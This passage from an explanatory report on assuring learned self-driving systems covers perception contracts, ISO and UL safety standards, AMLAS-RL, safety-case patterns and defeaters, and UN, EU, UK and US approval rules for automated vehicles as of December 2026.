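In the example, where estimates may be 20% too high or too low, a reading of 36 metres could come from any true gap between 30 and 45 metres. The correction picks the riskiest value, 30 metres, and the controller acts as if that were the true gap. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) had earlier used learned inverse contracts like this for control.

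Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected car stays in R under three assumptions: the controller is safe when perception is perfect, the set M⁻¹(y) always contains the true state, and an action that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in every less risky one. The last assumption is natural for braking, since an action that is safe with a 30-metre gap is normally safe with a 45-metre gap. It fits steering less well. In the paper's lane example, risk is the distance from the centre of the lane, so cars at the left and right edges have equal risk but need opposite corrections.

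The tests covered 54 scenarios of adaptive cruise control in CARLA, combining three road shapes, six weather conditions and three controllers. The car drove safely in all 54 when it received the true distances. When two learned networks estimated the lane and the vehicle ahead, it drove safely in the nine clear-weather scenarios and failed in all 45 with fog and rain. With the correction, it drove safely in 33 of those 45, and driving time increased by an average of 2.8%.

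Results depended on the controller. The correction rescued all 15 bad-weather scenarios with one steering method, 12 with another and 6 with the third, although all three used the same perception networks. The controller affects where the car goes, which affects the perception errors that occur. Evidence for a contract therefore may not carry over when a developer changes the planner.

Miao and colleagues attribute the 12 remaining failures to states that lay outside the predicted set, which violates the second assumption. They had learned the set from 5,000 examples collected in three hours of simulated driving. On new data it contained the true state 91.2% of the time, but the proof requires 100%. At ten estimates a second, the true state would be outside the set about once a second on average. Many of these misses are harmless, but the theorem no longer applies to a drive in which they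 occur.

The network that predicts the set receives only three estimates (the car's angle and position in the lane, and the gap ahead), not the image, so it has no direct information about the weather. That may be why the correction added about as much time in clear weather as in fog. A version that also received a separate visibility reading could be less cautious on clear days and more cautious in fog.

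A contract also needs outputs that developers can compare with true values, such as the gap to a vehicle. The fifty numbers produced by a background-invariant encoder have no true values, so to use a contract, developers would have to train an additional output that estimates the gap from those numbers and have the controller act on that estimate.

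## Safety cases, standards and approval for learned driving policies

A safety case for a self-driving car combines evidence from tests, monitors and perception contracts into a structured argument that the car is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft and nuclear plants, whose parts they design to precise specifications. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety cases are harder to write for AI. Developers discover much of what a model does only after training it, they often have no agreed correct answer to score it against, and they may depend on a pretrained model that another company updates. A carmaker that builds on such a model can freeze the copy in its cars, but it doesn't control what changes in the next version.

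### Faults, and hazards without a fault

ISO 26262 is the main safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It covers faults, such as a broken camera connection or a programming error. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S1 to S3), exposure (how often the situation arises, E1 to E4) and controllability (how hard it is for people to avoid the harm, C1 to C3), as Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. The sum of the three numbers determines the safety level. A total of 10 gives level D, which has the strictest development rules, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Hazards with lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

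A learned encoder can cause harm even when the camera, the chip and the code all work as designed, for example if it gives wet and dry roads the same representation.

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It addresses hazards that arise because a working system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when glare misleads a camera, or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger each hazard and set a limit on the remaining risk, for example no more than the risk from a competent human driver. They then turn that limit into measurable test targets.

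Abbaspour and colleagues apply ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The hazard is that the car mistakes a similar road nearby for the motorway and offers the feature there. They rate it S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, a total of 6, so ISO 26262 requires only quality management. ISO 21448 still requires an assessment of the remaining risk, because the error could cause severe injuries that a driver can't always prevent. In a car without a driver, the controllability rating would rise to C3 and the same hazard would reach level A.

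The hard part of applying ISO 21448 is finding the triggering conditions. Engineers can easily list glare, but they are unlikely to anticipate that an encoder might fail to distinguish a cyclist in a brown coat from a brick wall in evening light.

### Standards for AI and for autonomous products

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds rules for AI in road vehicles. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, link each one to requirements on the training data, test the component alone and in the vehicle, and monitor it after release. For the motorway detector, Abbaspour and colleagues suggest that accuracy should fall by less than 1% with moderate camera noise and light to moderate rain or fog, and differ by no more than 2% between wet and dry roads. These invariance requirements suit the detector because rain doesn't change whether a road is a motorway, but they would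 be wrong for the part of the system that chooses the speed, which should respond to the weather.

Abbaspour and colleagues also require the detector to be right at least 99% of the time, with no more than one false classification in ten hours. At five outputs a second, it produces 180,000 outputs in ten hours, so 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors. A detector could therefore meet the accuracy requirement while making 1,800 times as many errors as the second limit allows, and a safety case that reported only the accuracy would not reveal this. They offer their list of requirements as a proof of concept.

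According to the same paper, the data rules in ISO/PAS 8800 apply to supervised, semi-supervised and unsupervised learning. Reinforcement learning isn't on that list, and it fits the rules poorly because its dataset depends on the policy being trained. For example, once a policy learns to brake early, it stops producing examples of emergency stops. Approving the data at the start of training therefore wouldn't cover the data that shaped the final encoder.

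UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020, covers autonomous products that operate without human supervision. It requires a safety case and independent assessment, and it lists topics the case must address, including machine learning. It sets no pass mark for driving performance and prescribes no road test, so the developer has to decide which changes an encoder may ignore and defend that decision. An assessor can use the list to notice that a case omits perception, but spotting a missing scenario, such as a child in front of a visually busy wall, requires technical judgement.

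### Adapting an assurance process to reinforcement learning

AMLAS, a six-stage process for building the safety argument for a machine-learning component, was designed for supervised learning. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. Their example is a simulated two-wheeled delivery vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle and limiting its time in eight unsafe zones.

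1. **Scoping:** engineers describe the system and its surroundings and set the safety requirements, as in the original process. The vehicle must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide in at most 10% of missions.
2. **Requirements:** for an object detector, engineers would translate these into limits such as an allowed rate of missed objects. A single action by a reinforcement-learning policy rarely has a known right answer, so the requirements apply to whole sequences of behaviour.
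3. **Data:** a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan replace the fixed datasets. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers don't see it. Any simulator must reproduce the real dynamics, cover the operating conditions and supply the kind of input that the real sensors will supply.
4. **Learning:** the developers write the reward, record it with their other design choices, train one or more policies and run the internal tests.
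5. **Verification:** the separate team tests the chosen policy, concentrating on situations where a high reward could hide unsafe behaviour.
6. **Deployment:** engineers test the policy inside the whole system. Their log of errors has to cover sequences of states, because the action that led to a crash may have come long before it.

CARLA would fail the data stage for any claim about wet braking, since its rain leaves tyre grip unchanged. The order of the stages also causes a problem, because developers plan the data before they write the reward in the learning stage, but the reward influences which situations the policy explores and therefore the data. Imrie and colleagues leave this overlap to future work. The overlap matters even more for an encoder such as DBC, because the reward also determines what it keeps from each image.

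| Test | Trials | Reached the goal | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, random starts | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification, starts near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |
| Model checking | 5,000 | 60.4% | 17.5 | 5.8% |

Model checking here means building a simplified probability model from 5,000 runs and calculating how often each outcome occurs. The vehicle appeared to pass until a separate team started it close to the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the data stage after such a result. The result is also a good argument for tests that the developers can't see in advance.

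The evidence that it passed the other tests is weaker than it looks. The limit is 20 steps in unsafe zones per mission, but the reported figure of 15.5 is an average, which could include many missions well over 20. A success rate of 60.8% in 500 trials has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60%. The 57.6% near the obstacle could also be due to chance.

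The paper also contains two slips that would matter in a real safety case. As printed, the reward formula subtracts a collision penalty of −10, which would add ten points. The printed formula for checking that the vehicle reaches its goal uses the number assigned to a collision. The vehicle's behaviour suggests that the software used the intended versions, but an assessor couldn't be sure from the document alone, so assessors need to compare the argument with the code.

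The vehicle's policy receives 48 range readings and no camera images, so the example illustrates the process without testing it on an encoder.

### Two ways of structuring the argument

A safety-case pattern is a reusable piece of argument with blanks to fill in. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents two patterns for models that take instructions from a user. One is for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions, such as reversing towards a pedestrian, and the other is for arguing that it accepts safe ones. The paper's approach, RAISE, begins with a hazard analysis and then splits each goal into smaller ones until evidence can support them.

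Yu and colleagues tried their safety case patterns on SimLingo, the VLA that did badly on Fail2Drive's unfamiliar routes. The argument divides the driving task into nine situations, such as overtaking, reversing and stopping, but not by weather or light. It includes the goal that SimLingo processes camera information properly, but the patterns don't develop that goal. Evidence about the encoder would go there. Yu and colleagues plan to cover perception inconsistencies later.

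As printed, their procedure also has no step for missing evidence or evidence against a goal. For each of the smallest goals, it calls for searching the system's documents for suitable evidence and attaching what is found. An analyst who followed it literally could support the camera goal with good benchmark scores and never look for the Fail2Drive results.

Assurance 2.0 addresses this by adding defeaters, which are explicit reasons why a claim might be false. The writers of a safety case have to refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Warwick and the driving company Wayve, provides a scheme for dividing such an argument so that nothing is left out. It splits development into requirements, testing and the period after release, and then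 into 15 activities. Each activity has ten sub-cases, covering its people, tools, methods, materials and environment and how to measure the quality of each, so a full case has at least 150.

The published examples of the scheme's application to Wayve's end-to-end system mostly concern process. For instance, the evidence that the test staff are suitable is their résumés and a report that checks their qualifications. A capable test manager makes good tests more likely, but a résumé doesn't show that the car detects a child in front of a visually busy wall. The worksheets for requirements and test staff have columns for claims, evidence and measurement, but none for defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim).

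The Warwick scheme is useful as a checklist for an organisation, and RAISE is useful for the hazard of unsafe instructions. Neither includes an argument about what the encoder may ignore, so a developer would have to write one.

### An example argument about changing backgrounds

A hypothetical driverless taxi has an operational design domain (ODD) limited to mapped city streets, speeds up to 50 km/h, visibility of at least 100 metres, and conditions without snow or ice. Its developer wants to support the claim that background changes do not cause unsafe actions within the ODD.

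The claim means little without definitions. Here, background means the items on a written list, such as building fronts, plants, clouds, shadows and advertisements. A background change counts only if it leaves the road users, signals, signs, road layout, grip and visibility the same. An action is unsafe if it brings the car closer to another road user than an agreed distance, or makes the car leave its lane or brake hard without reason.

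| Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the background list affects the right action | Review by road-safety specialists, checked against crash records | A school building is harmless but makes children more likely |
| The car stays safe when only listed items change | Paired closed-loop tests in a simulator, with a sample repeated on a track | Simulated walls and shadows may lack the details that confuse the encoder |
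| The car responds to hazards in front of every listed background | Tests that combine each hazard with each background | A person may look unlike any in the tests, for example while carrying a mattress |
| The car recognises when it is about to leave the ODD | Timed tests in real fog, with a monitor that reads raw images or another sensor | Fog may thicken faster than the car can slow down |
| The evidence describes the software now in the cars | Version records and repeated tests after every update | A new planner may take the car into situations that the old tests never reached |

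Some of these doubts should change the design as well as the tests. For example, the doubt about the school is a reason to take school buildings off the background list and use the car's map to lower its speed limit near them. Testers could address the doubt about simulated walls by placing large printed panels behind a child-sized dummy on a track. This would reduce the doubt but not remove it, because printed panels differ from a real street.

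The amount of evidence needed depends on the safety target. Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example. If the taxi passes ten distinct backgrounds per kilometre, it may fail on at most one in ten million. By the rule of three, the developer would need 30 million paired tests without a failure. If a separate radar-based brake prevented harm in 99% of failures, 300,000 tests would be enough. The developer would then have to show that the brake prevents harm in 99% of these failures, including those in which the camera misses a person who also reflects radar weakly.

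### When an update changes what the encoder ignores

Changing the reward can change an encoder in ways the developer doesn't intend. Suppose the developer adds a penalty for harsh braking to make the ride more comfortable. The retrained policy makes fewer emergency stops, so an encoder trained on the on-policy bisimulation distance may begin to represent wet and dry roads the same way. The update could therefore weaken the car's response to rain, although it had nothing to do with weather.

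After an update that changes the encoder, the review of the background list remains valid because it concerns the road, not the software. The developer has to repeat the paired tests and recalibrate any monitor that uses the encoder's output. As a quick preliminary check, the developer can run the old and new encoders on stored pairs of similar images that require different actions. If the new encoder represents the images in a pair as much more alike than the old one did, relative to each encoder's typical distances, the update needs investigation. The check can't show that an update is safe, because the policy may ignore information that the encoder still provides.

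Monitoring after release may reveal a problem before it causes many crashes. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulation, summarises research that the European Commission presented in October. The research used recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Monitoring following distance could show that an update makes cars follow too closely, but it would not show that a car had failed to detect a pedestrian.

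Abbaspour and colleagues report that ISO/PAS 8800 requires re-approval of a modified AI system before it returns to operation. The Netherlands has proposed that, under the UN rules described below, authorities instead approve a company's system for managing its data, models, tests and changes, without re-approving each model update. That would get repairs into cars sooner. But Waymo's school-bus fault came from an ordinary software release, so an approved process should at least include a full set of hazard tests for every release.

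### Approval rules in December 2026

Countries regulate new vehicles in two main ways. Under type approval, an authority checks a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. Under self-certification, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the rules, and the authority can act later if it does not.

The UN has written rules for both. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted them on 24 June. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval, and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 is for the parties to a separate agreement, which include the United States. The regulation isn't yet in force. A legal notice from the UN (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, so the regulation can't take effect before the end of January 2027, and it fails if more than a fifth of them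 object. The GTR has no direct force in any country. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of it, but can decline if it gives its reasons.

Both texts cover systems that perform the whole driving task within an ODD. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), this includes cars whose driver may look away but must take over on request. Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation* states that the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. According to a report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass marks.

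In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs type approval for fully automated vehicles, and its current version dates from March 2026. The 2022 text requires the system to be able to recognise conditions including rain, snow, fog and light level. A car with a weather-invariant encoder would need a separate weather detector to meet that requirement. Driver-assistance systems come under a UN regulation instead, which leaves the driver responsible at all times.

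In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. The Act uses careful and competent human drivers as the standard and leaves most technical detail to later regulations. In 2025, the government said it aimed to bring the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

In the United States, manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. These standards cover brakes, lights and crash protection, among other things, but none includes a test of whether a car can drive itself in fog. NHTSA has studied how 81 of them could apply to automated vehicles. It is also collecting comments until July 2027 on new guidance, which will be voluntary and may include chapters on safety cases and testing.

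| Rules | Weather limits | Simulation evidence | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and GTR No. 26 | The manufacturer describes them as part of the ODD | Accepted alongside track and road tests if the tools are credible | Under type approval, changes that affect the approval go back to the authority |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | The manufacturer sets measurable limits, and the car must recognise them | Accepted if the manufacturer shows that the tools are credible | Changes that affect the approval go back to the authority |
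| Great Britain's 2024 Act | The authorisation states where and in what circumstances the car may drive itself | No method set in the Act | The company must keep the car up to the standard, and the government can withdraw authorisation |
| US federal rules | None for automated driving | None required | No approval before release, but the company must recall unsafe vehicles |

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the UN requirement to include weather and lighting in the operational design domain (ODD). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) mentions the criteria for virtual test tools, and the EU's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has published technical guidance on assessing such tools. None of these rules sets a visibility at which every car must stop, so two companies can gain approval with very different limits for fog.

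The UN rules also leave questions about learned policies unanswered. In October 2026, Japan proposed a discussion of end-to-end systems, because investigators may be unable to see how such a system reached a decision, reproduce the decision or find the cause of a crash. The United Kingdom has identified requirements in the new regulation that have no instructions for assessing them, so assessors could interpret the same requirement differently.

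### The case for flexibility, and the danger in it

A flexible safety case lets authorities assess very different vehicles under one set of rules. A slow airport shuttle and a motorway lorry need different evidence, and a fixed list of tests would suit one of them badly. Developers are also tempted to train for fixed tests. On NAVSIM, augmentation helped mainly against the kinds of image damage it imitated, so a car could pass a standard fog test and still fail in other fog. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026) favours performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. Siddartha Khastgir, an author of the Warwick framework, welcomed the UN rules as technology-neutral in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026).

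The same freedom lets a developer argue for a conclusion it has already chosen. Suppose the taxi fails five of 10,000 paired tests, and all five involve tree shadows. The developer could improve the encoder, or it could remove tree shadows from the background list, report no failures in the remaining tests, and leave the wording of the claim unchanged. Removing snow from the ODD can be legitimate because the taxi can stop service when snow is forecast, but the taxi can't avoid tree shadows.

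Chen and colleagues acknowledge that developers sometimes write safety cases to document decisions already made, and that confirmation bias remains a problem even in Assurance 2.0. Defeaters help only if the people writing them have a reason to find them. Draft UN guidance gives manufacturers a lot of discretion. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers explain how they apply the standard of a competent and careful driver, and the guidance does not presume that any one approach is better.

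The criticism is strong enough to justify some fixed requirements, but not to justify abandoning safety cases. Developers should register their definitions and pass marks before testing, and an independent team should hold tests that the developers can't see, as in AMLAS-RL. Authorities could add a few tests for every car, such as a child in front of a busy wall and a stopped vehicle in fog. China is already combining safety cases with fixed requirements in a national regulation that builds on the draft GTR and adds more detailed provisions. An authority could publish the hazards in advance but choose the backgrounds at random on the day of the test, to stop developers from training on it.
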